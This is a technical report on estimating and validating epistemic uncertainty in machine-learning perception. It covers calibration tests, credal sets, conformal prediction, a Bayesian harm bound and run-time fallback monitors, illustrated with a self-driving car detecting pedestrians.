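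Some papers instead show that the estimate shrinks as the training set grows. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, points out that this shrinkage is built into the formula of at least one widely used estimator, so it is not evidence that the estimate is right.

Selective prediction, active learning and detection normally use only the order of the estimates. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change which images the model declines, which labels it requests or its AUROC. Good results on these tasks therefore cannot show whether the estimates are the right size, for example whether a standard deviation of 14 centimetres should have been 14 metres.

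### From ordinary to epistemic calibration

Calibration does test the size of a number. A model $h$ for a yes-or-no outcome is *calibrated* if, for every probability $\hat p$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y=1\mid h(X)=\hat p)=\hat p$$

Pedestrians should make up 80 per cent of the shapes that receive a prediction of 0.8. To check this, the engineer sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency of pedestrians. If the average prediction in a bin is 0.8 and 740 of its 1,000 shapes are pedestrians, the gap is 0.06. The average gap, weighted by the number of shapes in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*.

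For an ensemble, this checks the averaged prediction and ignores the spread. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a stricter condition called *epistemic calibration*. Write $\Psi$ for the whole second-order distribution that the model reports and $\Delta_\Psi$ for its mean. The model is epistemically calibrated if, for every $\Psi$,

$$P(Y=1\mid \Pi(X)=\Psi)=\Delta_\Psi$$

where $\Pi(X)$ is the distribution reported for input $X$. The frequency now has to be right separately for every pattern of predictions. Suppose an ensemble's mean is 0.8 for two equally large groups of shapes. The networks agree closely on one group, and 90 per cent of those shapes are pedestrians. They disagree on the other, where the figure is 70 per cent. The overall frequency is 80 per cent, so the ensemble passes the ordinary test. It fails Hoarau's.

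Hoarau's Proposition 1 restates the condition in terms of the epistemic estimate. With $r_\Psi$ for the frequency $P(Y=1\mid\Pi(X)=\Psi)$ and $\phi$ for the prediction of one model drawn from $\Psi$, the model is epistemically calibrated exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Psi}\big[(r_\Psi-\phi)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_{\phi\sim\Psi}(\phi)$$

The right side is the epistemic estimate, and the left side is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and the observed frequency. Hoarau concludes that a calibrated estimate matches the true error of the individual models. But the proof expands the left side into

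$$(r_\Psi-\Delta_\Psi)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\phi\sim\Psi}(\phi)$$

The variance appears on both sides and cancels, so the test checks only whether the mean is right, not the size of the spread. For example, three networks that output 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a hundred times the variance of three that output 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. Yet both ensembles pass if 80 per cent of the shapes are pedestrians, and both miss by 0.01 if 70 per cent are.

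The impossibility theorem follows from the same condition. In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives:

$$P(Y=1\mid \text{mean},\,\text{spread})=P(Y=1\mid\text{mean})$$

Hoarau presents this as a proof that such a model cannot encode its bias in its spread. Once the mean is known, the spread can therefore help catch wrong yes-or-no answers only if the model is *not* epistemically calibrated, as in the example with 90 and 70 per cent.

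### The error measure and the benchmark

To measure how far a model is from this condition, Hoarau groups inputs that receive similar sets of predictions. The *expected epistemic calibration error* is

$$\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\big(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_{h,m}\big)^2-\mathrm{trust}_m\right|$$

Here $|B_m|/N$ is the share of inputs in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the observed frequency of "yes", $\mathrm{conf}_{h,m}$ is the average prediction of ensemble member $h$, and $\mathrm{trust}_m$ is the average epistemic estimate. Hoarau proves that the measure converges to the true error as the numbers of inputs, ensemble members and groups grow.

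The benchmark turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not", and used a compressed version of each image. These were the errors:

| Method | Epistemic calibration error |
|---|---|
| DropConnect (switches off random weights) | 0.00 on all ten tasks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.01 |
| Random forest (100 decision trees) | 0.03 to 0.04 |
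| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.00 on nine tasks, 0.24 on trucks |

In the limit, the error is the average squared gap between frequency and mean, so the small numbers make the methods look more accurate than they are. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1 in probability, and an error of 0.04 to a gap of 0.2.

When the groups are too broad, the measure can also penalise a model whose means are right. Suppose one network outputs 0.7 for one image and 0.9 for another, a second network outputs 0.9 and 0.7, and the observed frequency in the group is 0.8. Each network averages 0.8 over the two images, so the squared gaps are zero. But the variance on each image is 0.01, so the reported error is also 0.01. Decision trees often disagree in different directions on different images, which may partly explain the random forest's poor result.

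### A model that passes and is wrong on every image

Hoarau describes the theorem as complementary to the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues. They hold that epistemic uncertainty "globally cannot" be estimated because of bias, while Hoarau holds that models "locally can" be trusted if they are epistemically calibrated. Jiménez and colleagues measure bias against the true probability for each input, whereas Hoarau measures it against the average over all inputs that receive the same reported distribution.

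That average can hide errors on individual images. Suppose 1,000 shapes all receive the same set of predictions, with a mean of 0.8. Half are in full view and have a true probability of 1.0 of being a pedestrian, while the rest are partly hidden and have a true probability of 0.6. About 800 of the shapes turn out to be pedestrians, so the model passes, yet the mean prediction is off by 0.2 on every image, which makes the true squared gap 0.04. The model would pass with any reported variance from 0 to 0.16, the largest possible with this mean.

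The error can be far worse for a rare group. Suppose the component also estimates the probability that a person is within 25 metres. A child at 20 metres can look like an adult at 28.6 metres. If 20 of 1,000 figures with this appearance are children at 20 metres, the rest are adults at 28.6 metres, and the component assigns every figure a probability of 0.02, it is perfectly calibrated across the 1,000. Yet the correct probability for each child was 1, and a better network could have given it.

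"Locally" therefore means "on average over images that the model treats alike", which is a weaker guarantee than the word suggests. The test is still useful because it catches errors that cancel out in the ordinary calibration test. An engineer whose component passes can claim that, for each pattern of predictions, pedestrians occur about as often as the component predicts. This claim applies only to yes-or-no outputs under conditions like those in the test data.

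### What several labels per image add

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, require the spread to be right as well. Let $f(x)$ be the second-order distribution that the model reports, $[x]$ the group of all inputs with that same report, and $f^*$ the true distribution of outcomes for an input. The model is *higher-order calibrated* if

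$$f(x)=f^*([x])$$

so the reported distribution has to match the actual mix of true probabilities in the group. For the 1,000 shapes above, the model would have to put half its weight on 1.0 and half on 0.6. The variance of that distribution is 0.04, which equals the true squared gap.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for entropy. Under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the group, and the epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. In the example, the total of 0.722 bits splits into 0.486 bits of aleatoric and 0.236 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

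One label per image cannot reveal the mix, because the labels are 80 per cent "pedestrian" whether every shape has a true probability of 0.8 or the shapes are split between 1.0 and 0.6. Two independent labels per image can. These are the expected counts for 1,000 images:

| True probabilities | Both "pedestrian" | Labels differ | Both "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every image | 640 | 320 | 40 |
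| 1.0 for half, 0.6 for half | 680 | 240 | 80 |

The number of images with differing labels varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, so a difference of 80 is easy to detect. The share of images with two "pedestrian" labels, minus the square of the mean, gives a variance of $0.68-0.8^2=0.04$.

In general, $k$ labels per image determine the first $k$ moments of the mix, the averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^k$. Two labels therefore give the mean and variance but not the full shape. For example, a group in which 80 per cent of images have a true probability of 0.9 and 20 per cent have 0.4 has the same mean (0.8) and variance (0.04) as the earlier group. Distinguishing the two groups takes a third label, and even then they differ only slightly. All three labels are "pedestrian" for 59.6 per cent of images in this group, compared with 60.8 per cent in the earlier one.

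The simplest way to achieve higher-order calibration leaves the network unchanged. The engineer groups the images in a calibration set by the network's prediction, collects several labels for each image, and reports the observed mix of label frequencies for each group. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people for the emotion it showed. The average error of the aleatoric estimate fell from 0.615 with one label per image to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten.

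On CIFAR-10 photographs, the error was 0.307 with two labels and 0.026 with fifty, while an ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308. The improvement with more labels is clear, but the absolute values are puzzling. The paper reports an average true entropy of 0.17 for these images, so always estimating zero should have given an error of about 0.17.

This method partly addresses the objection that no model has access to the truth, because the extra labels provide information about it. It also captures some model bias, because its epistemic estimate reflects differences between images that the network wrongly treats as alike. But the estimate is an average for the group, so the engineer cannot use it to identify which of the 1,000 shapes are the hidden ones.

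It also needs independent labels drawn from the true distribution of outcomes, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, occur only once. A street scene also occurs only once. If five people label a blurred shape in it, their labels show how much people disagree, but a pedestrian was either there or not, and all five people may be wrong.

### An amount, a lower bound or a ranking

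An engineer can read an epistemic estimate in three ways, and each requires different evidence. The five networks gave an estimate of 0.23 square metres for the adult at 20 metres.

| Reading | What the engineer claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute amount | The epistemic uncertainty is 0.23 square metres | The estimate covers the bias and all of the variance, at the right scale |
| Lower bound | It is at least 0.23 square metres | The estimate measures a real part of the error and does not exceed it |
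| Ranking | It is higher here than where the estimate is 0.1 | Errors rise with the estimate on representative inputs |

The absolute reading is almost never defensible. Higher-order calibration comes closest, but only for averages over groups and only where repeated labels exist.

For safety-critical applications, Jiménez and colleagues recommend reading the estimate as a lower bound, assessing bias separately, and using several methods, because each method captures different components. Squared bias and the two parts of the variance cannot be negative, so an estimate that leaves some of them out is a lower bound on their total. For the child at 20 metres, the estimate of 0.02 square metres is well below the squared error of about 74 square metres.

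That example also shows that, in a safety argument, a lower bound on the error can only count against the component. To claim that the component locates pedestrians to within half a metre, the engineer needs an *upper* bound. If the networks differ by more than the requirement allows, the engineer knows that something is wrong, but close agreement supports no claim about the error.

Reading the estimate as a ranking is easiest to support, because selective prediction and similar tests check the ranking directly. That evidence applies only to the kinds of input tested, and a shared mistake can reverse the order, as it did for the child and the adult.

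### When the estimate is not a lower bound

Reading the estimate as a lower bound can be wrong. Some methods do not measure any real part of the error, and in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave estimates far above the reference variance.

A deep ensemble can also overestimate the uncertainty if the car uses the networks' average prediction, because averaging removes most of the procedural variance that the estimate includes. For example, if the variance between ten networks is 1 square metre, the data part is 0.2 and there is no bias, the expected squared error of the average, excluding noise, is only 0.3. The bound holds for the average only if the bias and the data part are large enough to offset the variance removed by averaging.

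The estimate also varies by chance, because practitioners often use only a handful of networks. If the predictions are Gaussian, the variance among five networks, calculated as the average squared deviation from their mean, exceeds the true variance between networks for about 29 per cent of images. A lower bound that holds on average can therefore fail on many individual images.

Young proves that the estimate can be wrong in either direction, with mutual information as the true amount. For a model that fits its training data exactly, the variance of the ensemble is

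$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the random starting weights, $x_\star$ is the new input, and $P_N$ keeps only the directions that the training data leave undetermined. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the estimate, although the data contain exactly as much information as before. Under a different kind of training, which leads every network to the same best prediction, the disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive.

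Jiménez and colleagues would count the scatter from the starting weights as procedural uncertainty, which a manufacturer faces when it installs a single network. Under their definition, a large $\alpha$ raises the true uncertainty as well as the estimate, so the bound may still hold.

Overestimates also make it unreliable to run several methods and take the largest estimate as the best lower bound. In the simulation, this would have selected the Laplace approximation, which overestimated the most. Before combining methods, an engineer should compare each method's estimate with a reference distribution and discard the methods whose estimates exceed it. Methods that use the same network design and images also tend to share biases, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

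### Whether the split is well defined

The disagreement over what counts as the true amount is part of a wider dispute. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total. Young shows that this definition conflicts with the usual measure.

In Young's example, every training input has $x=0$, and each label is a fair coin toss. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label at $x=1$, where there are no training data. Mutual information classes the uncertainty at $x=1$ as entirely epistemic, because knowing the bit would remove it. But more training data never reduce this uncertainty, so it is not epistemic on the standard definition, even though a single observation at $x=1$ would remove it.

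Young concludes that calling uncertainty "reducible" is meaningless without specifying where the new data will come from. The manufacturer may record in business districts for another year and learn almost nothing about children, while one morning of recording outside a school would help. If a fraction $\eta$ of the images comes from the missing region, the uncertainty there barely falls until the number of images approaches $1/\eta$. For example, if 1 image in 100,000 comes from that region, the first 10,000 images make almost no difference.

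Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and give a case where they conflict. Suppose a model has narrowed the probability of an outcome to two candidates, 0 and 1. Measures of disagreement put the epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, because the two candidates are as far apart as possible. Those who count the remaining candidates put it close to zero, because only two are left. A third school looks at how much training data lies near the input, which the example does not specify.

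Researchers also disagree about how to classify model bias. If a straight line is the wrong shape for the data, some call the remaining error aleatoric because more data will not remove it unless the model changes, while others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. This report calls it epistemic, but an assessor who calls it aleatoric would interpret the same safety document differently.

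Bickford Smith and colleagues want to replace the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They start from the decision to be made and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's beliefs. This is the variance for squared error and the entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much that uncertainty is expected to fall under a stated plan for gathering data. They treat accuracy as a separate matter that only outside evidence can establish, because all of these expectations come from the model's own beliefs.

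In a 2026 reply quoted by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors defend the distinction and attribute the alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms remain useful, particularly for choosing training data, as long as authors state which definition they use and what they want the estimate for.

Dropping the split would matter little for the braking system. The survey notes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when an agent is forced to decide, and a car that may be 8 metres wrong about where a pedestrian is should slow down whatever the reason. Dropping it would matter more to the engineer who has to improve the component, because the split is meant to show whether to collect images and retrain or to add a sensor and loosen the requirement.

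The estimates are a poor guide to whether more data would help, since bias can end up in the aleatoric part. The engineer can test this better by adding 500 images of children to the training set, retraining several times, and measuring the error on children who appear in neither the original set nor the added images. If the error falls from 8 metres to 2, more data of that kind helps, whether the uncertainty was labelled epistemic or aleatoric. If it stays at 8, the engineer should check the regularisation, the labels and the camera before paying for more recordings.

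## Adding other uncertainty methods to cover the gaps

To cover what an ensemble's estimate leaves out, an engineer can add a method that uses other information, such as the network's measured errors on new images or a list of hypotheses about the world with a probability for each. Each method still has gaps, and combining two methods helps little where both have the same gap.

### Predicting the error directly

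Direct error prediction trains a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty as *excess risk*, which is the network's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. For squared error, this is the squared gap between the installed network and the truth, whether it comes from bias or variance. The procedure for estimating it is short:

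1. Run the trained network on validation images that it was not trained on.
2. Calculate the loss on each image.
3. Train an error predictor $e(x)$ on the pairs of image and loss.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, $a(x)$, and report $e(x)-a(x)$.

The noise can be estimated from repeated measurements of the same input. Where none exist, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise estimate to zero. The epistemic uncertainty estimate then includes the noise and is too high on average, which is safer for a braking system than too low. The validation images have to be ones the model wasn't trained on, because errors on the training images are usually too small.

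Suppose the validation set includes ten children at 20 metres, and the network places each of them 8.6 metres too far away. The error predictor then has ten examples, each with a squared error of about 74 square metres. Even if regularisation lets it learn only a quarter of that, as happened with the distance correction for children, it will output about 18 square metres, compared with the ensemble's estimate of 0.02.

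If the validation set contains no children, the error predictor has no errors on children to learn from. It also has trouble when a child looks just like an adult at 28.6 metres. If 20 of 1,000 such figures are children, they raise the group's average squared error by only about 1.5 square metres, and the error predictor will output that average for every figure unless it can tell the children from the adults.

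Lahlou and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. To get errors on unfamiliar images without collecting new images, they trained networks on some CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the errors on the remaining classes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual error on the house numbers was 0.426, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.933 for detecting the house numbers.

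The ranking improved modestly. The estimated sizes of the errors improved more clearly in a second test, on how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. In that test, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while the error predictor's estimates had the right order of magnitude.

### Replacing one probability with a set

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, usually one that contains every weighted average of its members. For a yes-or-no output, it is an interval of probabilities. If three networks estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian as 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the credal set runs from 0.6 to 0.9.

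*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) treats the extent of the set of distributions as epistemic uncertainty and the randomness within each distribution as aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty is therefore also a range. If the probability of a yes-or-no outcome lies between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the entropy lies between 0.97 and 0.47 bits.

A single network can also produce such a set. In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) train a network to output a degree of belief for groups of classes as well as single classes. In an example adapted from theirs, the network assigns 0.5 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "vehicle" and 0.4 to "pedestrian or cyclist". The 0.4 could belong to either class, so the probability of a pedestrian lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and that of a cyclist between 0 and 0.4. A system that needs single numbers can split the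 0.4 evenly, which gives 0.7 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for a cyclist.

A hundred classes form about $10^{30}$ groups, so the network uses only a limited number of them, those whose classes overlap most in the training images. During training, the target is 1 for every group that contains the correct class and 0 for the rest.

These targets don't indicate how wide the set should be. If the loss scores each group separately, the best output for a group is the probability that it contains the correct class. With true probabilities of 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a cyclist, the best output for the pair is 0.9. No probability is left undivided between the two classes ($0.9-0.6-0.3=0$), so an ideally trained network would output ordinary probabilities. Any width comes from imperfect training, and engineers need to test it before treating it as a measure of ignorance.

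### Whether ignorance requires a set

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1 in 52. But if the pack may have duplicates, jokers or missing cards, they object to using one distribution to represent what is unknown about it, because weak evidence and no evidence can then look the same.

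Part of their case is that a prior meant to express ignorance can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose an engineer knows only that a pedestrian is between 10 and 30 metres away. Spreading the probability evenly over distance gives a 25 per cent chance that the person is within 15 metres. Spreading it evenly over apparent height, which is proportional to one divided by the distance, gives 50 per cent. A credal set can include both distributions. (The paper gives the Jeffreys prior as an example of this fault, but Harold Jeffreys designed that prior to avoid it.)

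A Bayesian can reply that this objection applies to the averaged prediction, not to the model behind it. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) notes that Bayesian learning already represents epistemic uncertainty with a second-order distribution. The model can therefore distinguish knowledge from ignorance even when the averaged predictions are the same. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias can both have a 0.5 probability of heads. After one head, the probability of another stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the coin of unknown bias, given a uniform prior.

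The reply is convincing about the coin, but it doesn't settle which prior to use for the pedestrian. Manchingal and colleagues concede that placing priors over priors might meet some of their objections, though it would require a lot of computation, and they do not want to abandon Bayesian methods. One compromise is credal Bayesian deep learning. As *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes it, this method starts with several priors and several likelihoods, applies Bayes' rule to every combination, and keeps the resulting set of posteriors.

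Manchingal and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, set-based methods detected unfamiliar images better than two Bayesian methods and two ensemble methods, and were also more accurate, with lower calibration error. Like any detection test, this one does not show that the sets have the right width.

The random-set network also ran as fast as an ordinary network, taking 1.91 milliseconds per image. The paper lists more than 13 seconds for a deep ensemble, which is hard to believe. The ensemble took five times as long to train as one network, so it probably had five members. Running five networks one after another should take about 10 milliseconds.

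### Testing whether the set contains the truth

A credal set is useful as a bound only if it contains the true distribution. Nobody can check this directly for a single street image, so Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) test a weaker condition in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*. They check whether some weighted average of the set's members is calibrated, which must be true if the set always contains the true distribution. The weights may differ from image to image.

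They train a small network to find the best weights, then measure the calibration error of the weighted prediction on separate test images. To estimate how large the error could be by chance alone, they repeatedly draw artificial labels from that prediction and recalculate the error. If the error with the real labels is larger than 95 per cent of the errors with artificial labels, they reject the set.

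They applied the test to six sets of ten predictions on each of two image datasets. The sets came from deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with two network designs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test rejected all six under one measure of calibration error and two under another. On CIFAR-10, it rejected two of the six under both measures.

A rejection is good evidence against a set but not proof, because the small network may have missed a better weighting. A pass is weaker evidence in a set's favour, since one dropout set passed under both measures despite being right on only 51 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images.

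In the pedestrian example, the set fails this way because all five networks place the child between 28.4 and 28.8 metres away. The set therefore excludes 20 metres, and no weighting of the predictions can give that distance. Faulty labels can also shift the whole set. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) observes that all existing credal predictors in deep learning assume precise labels.

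### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors to put an interval around each prediction. It needs a trained network and a calibration set of images with known distances, none of them used in training. With 999 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, the procedure is:

1. Calculate a score for each calibration image, such as the absolute error $|y-\hat y|$.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
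3. Take the 900th smallest as the threshold $q$. In general the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ the permitted share of misses. Here it is $1000\times0.9=900$.
4. For each new image, output the interval from $\hat y-q$ to $\hat y+q$.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds however bad the network is. If every predicted distance is 5 metres too large, the scores will be around 5 metres and the interval will be correspondingly wide.

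The interval therefore covers bias. Manchingal and colleagues describe conformal prediction as basically a model of aleatoric uncertainty, but in this example the interval's width comes almost entirely from bias. Jiménez and colleagues more accurately describe it as a complement to epistemic estimates that does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With different sets of 999 images, the true coverage varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. This assumes the images are independent, and 999 consecutive frames from one drive would contain far less information.

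The guarantee is also an average over inputs, which matters more for safety. Suppose nine tenths of the images are clear daytime scenes and one tenth are foggy. If the intervals contain the true distance in 95 per cent of the daytime images and 45 per cent of the foggy ones, the overall coverage is

$$0.9\times95\%+0.1\times45\%=90\%$$

The component meets its target but is wrong on more than half of foggy images. If the car moves to a region where half the images are foggy, coverage drops to 70 per cent, although the network performs exactly as before in each condition.

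An engineer can correct for a known change in the mix of conditions by reweighting the calibration scores. Fog has become five times as common, so each foggy score gets a weight of 5 and each daytime score a weight of 5/9. The new threshold brings average coverage back to about 90 per cent, but coverage in fog can still be lower than by day. If the calibration set contains no fog, there are no foggy scores to reweight.

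Calculating a separate threshold for each group gives each group its own guarantee. A 90 per cent target needs at least nine calibration images per group. With only ten images of children, the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. The car also has to recognise the group from its inputs. A fog sensor can select the threshold for fog, but a network that mistakes a child for a distant adult will select the threshold for adults.

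Dividing each score by an uncertainty estimate makes the intervals narrower where the estimate is low. This helps if the estimate ranks errors well and does harm otherwise. Suppose the engineer divides by the ensemble's epistemic standard deviation and gets a threshold of 4. The standard deviation for the child is 14 centimetres, so the interval is 28.6 metres plus or minus 56 centimetres, which misses the child. A constant interval of plus or minus 2 metres would also miss the child, but it would look less precise.

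### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any plausible hypothesis. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the true probability of harm from the observed data and a list of hypotheses about the world, with a prior probability and a probability of harm for each.

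They compare the method to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can go against that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm, that estimate cannot be lower than the correct one. The Bayesian version drops theories that the data have made implausible, so that absurd theories don't determine the result.

Let $\tau$ be a hypothesis and $D$ the data. The method ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. Call the kept set $I^\alpha$, and let $\tau^*$ be the true hypothesis. If $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is its prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

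$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

for every action $x$ and at every time. The data need not be independent. For independent data from one source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm. That bound holds once there are enough data, but the theorem does not specify how many are enough.

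Suppose there are two hypotheses about a street: only adults use it, with a posterior of 0.98, or children use it too, with a posterior of 0.02. If the car keeps its speed, the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent under the first and 30 per cent under the second. The weighted average is 0.7 per cent, but if $\alpha$ is no more than 0.02, the bound is 30 per cent. With a prior of 0.1 for the true hypothesis and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005, so the method keeps the hypothesis about children.

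The guarantee fails if the engineer never listed that hypothesis. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero regardless of the data. The condition becomes $\alpha<0$, which no usable value of $\alpha$ satisfies. The software can still calculate a maximum over the remaining hypotheses, and it will output 0.1 per cent when the true probability is 30 per cent.

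More data will not fix this. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the truth. If all of those assume adults, more data will increase the guardrail's confidence in a bound that is 300 times too low. The method accounts for harm under unlikely hypotheses on the list, but not for anything outside it, such as the mattress for which the model has no category.

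Even when the list includes the truth, the bound can be too cautious to use. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a game where an agent chooses among ten options and a hidden pattern of ten binary digits determines the rewards. Too high a reward causes an explosion. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one based on the weighted average.

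The prior gave each of the 1,024 possible patterns the same probability, so a 95 per cent guarantee required $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. The true pattern was always one of these, so the game did not test what happens when it is missing. A car would also need a posterior over far more complicated hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to calculate this posterior efficiently and how to correct for errors in the calculation.

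### Whether combining methods helps

Adding a second method helps most when it draws on information that the first one lacks.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can add to an ensemble | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct error prediction | Errors on validation images, noise estimate | Expected excess error for each image | Bias, and variance from the data | Errors absent from the validation images |
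| Credal and random sets | Several models, or one network trained on groups of classes | A range of probabilities | An explicit range instead of an average | Mistakes that the whole set shares |
| Conformal prediction | Errors on calibration images | An interval with a set average coverage | Total error, including bias | Groups with poor coverage, unknown shifts |
| Posterior bound on harm | Hypotheses, priors, data | An upper bound on the probability of harm | Harm under unlikely hypotheses | Hypotheses that nobody listed |

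Suppose two methods each miss 10 per cent of large errors, and the car slows down if either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10 per cent and the second method adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate $p$ for each method and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

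With a correlation of 0.5, the two methods together miss 5.5 per cent of errors, so the second method also misses more than half of the errors that the first misses. If each method raises false alarms on 5 per cent of images, the combination can raise them on up to 10 per cent.

Methods trained on the same images can still complement each other to some extent. The error predictor that Lahlou and colleagues tested on the house numbers combined an estimate of how common similar images were in training with the variance from another uncertainty method. That method alone had a rank correlation of 0.378 with the actual errors, and the combination reached 0.426. Lahlou and colleagues added no outside images, so the gain came from using the existing ones differently, in particular from holding out whole classes to produce errors.

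Reweighting similar models achieved less. Jürgens and colleagues tested sets of ten predictions from networks with the same design and training data. The learned weights changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with a plain average, and on CIFAR-100 all six sets were still rejected under the stricter measure.

Neither experiment counted how often two methods miss the same error, but an engineer can count this on held-out images. Suppose 200 of these images have distance errors above 2 metres, and the ensemble gives a low estimate on 40 of them and the error predictor on 30. If the misses were independent, both methods would miss about 6 images. If both miss 24, the error predictor has caught only 16 of the 40 that the ensemble missed. If most of the 24 show children, a third estimate from the same recordings is unlikely to catch them, but a lidar or new recordings outside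 a school might.

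## Using the estimate to trigger a fallback during operation

To build a run-time monitor that triggers a fallback when the uncertainty estimate is too high, an engineer takes four steps:

1. Choose the signal, which is the number the monitor compares with a threshold.
2. Set the threshold on data that played no part in training the network and will play none in testing the monitor.
3. Define what the system does when the monitor raises an alarm.
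4. On fresh test data, count the failures without an alarm (missed failures) and the alarms on frames the network got right (false alarms).

The epistemic estimate alone is often a poor signal for triggering a fallback, because it is zero when every network in an ensemble assigns the same 0.5 probability to a blurred shape at dusk. Total uncertainty would trigger the fallback in this case.

A signal can also leave out most of what makes a prediction unreliable. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained tens of thousands of models, mostly on synthetic patient records, to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When only the training sample varied, with 10,000 patients in each, a model disagreed with the majority 1 per cent of the time on whether a patient's risk exceeded 10 per cent. The rate was 11 per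 cent when the type of model, the measurement definitions and the hospital also varied. A monitor that reacts only to variation between training samples would therefore refer few patients to a doctor, however much the other factors matter. Barreñada and colleagues still consider such a monitor a good start.

The threshold needs to be tuned on its own data, because tuning it on the test set fits it to the particular failures in that set. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify the model. They want a plan for responding immediately to each alert, assessing its impact and correcting its cause.

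### Choosing a fallback

Discarding uncertain detections is a dangerous fallback for a car. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that correct and false detections have overlapping uncertainties, so a threshold that removes false detections also removes some real objects. The car should respond to an uncertain pedestrian detection as if the pedestrian were real. If the network misses a person entirely, there is no uncertainty estimate for that person, so the monitor needs a signal for the whole image or from another sensor.

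The alarm also has to come early enough. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measures this as timeliness, the number of time steps between an alarm and the safety violation. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has 0.57 seconds to start braking, or about five frames at ten frames a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but use up much of that time. Handing over to a driver who is looking elsewhere would take too long.

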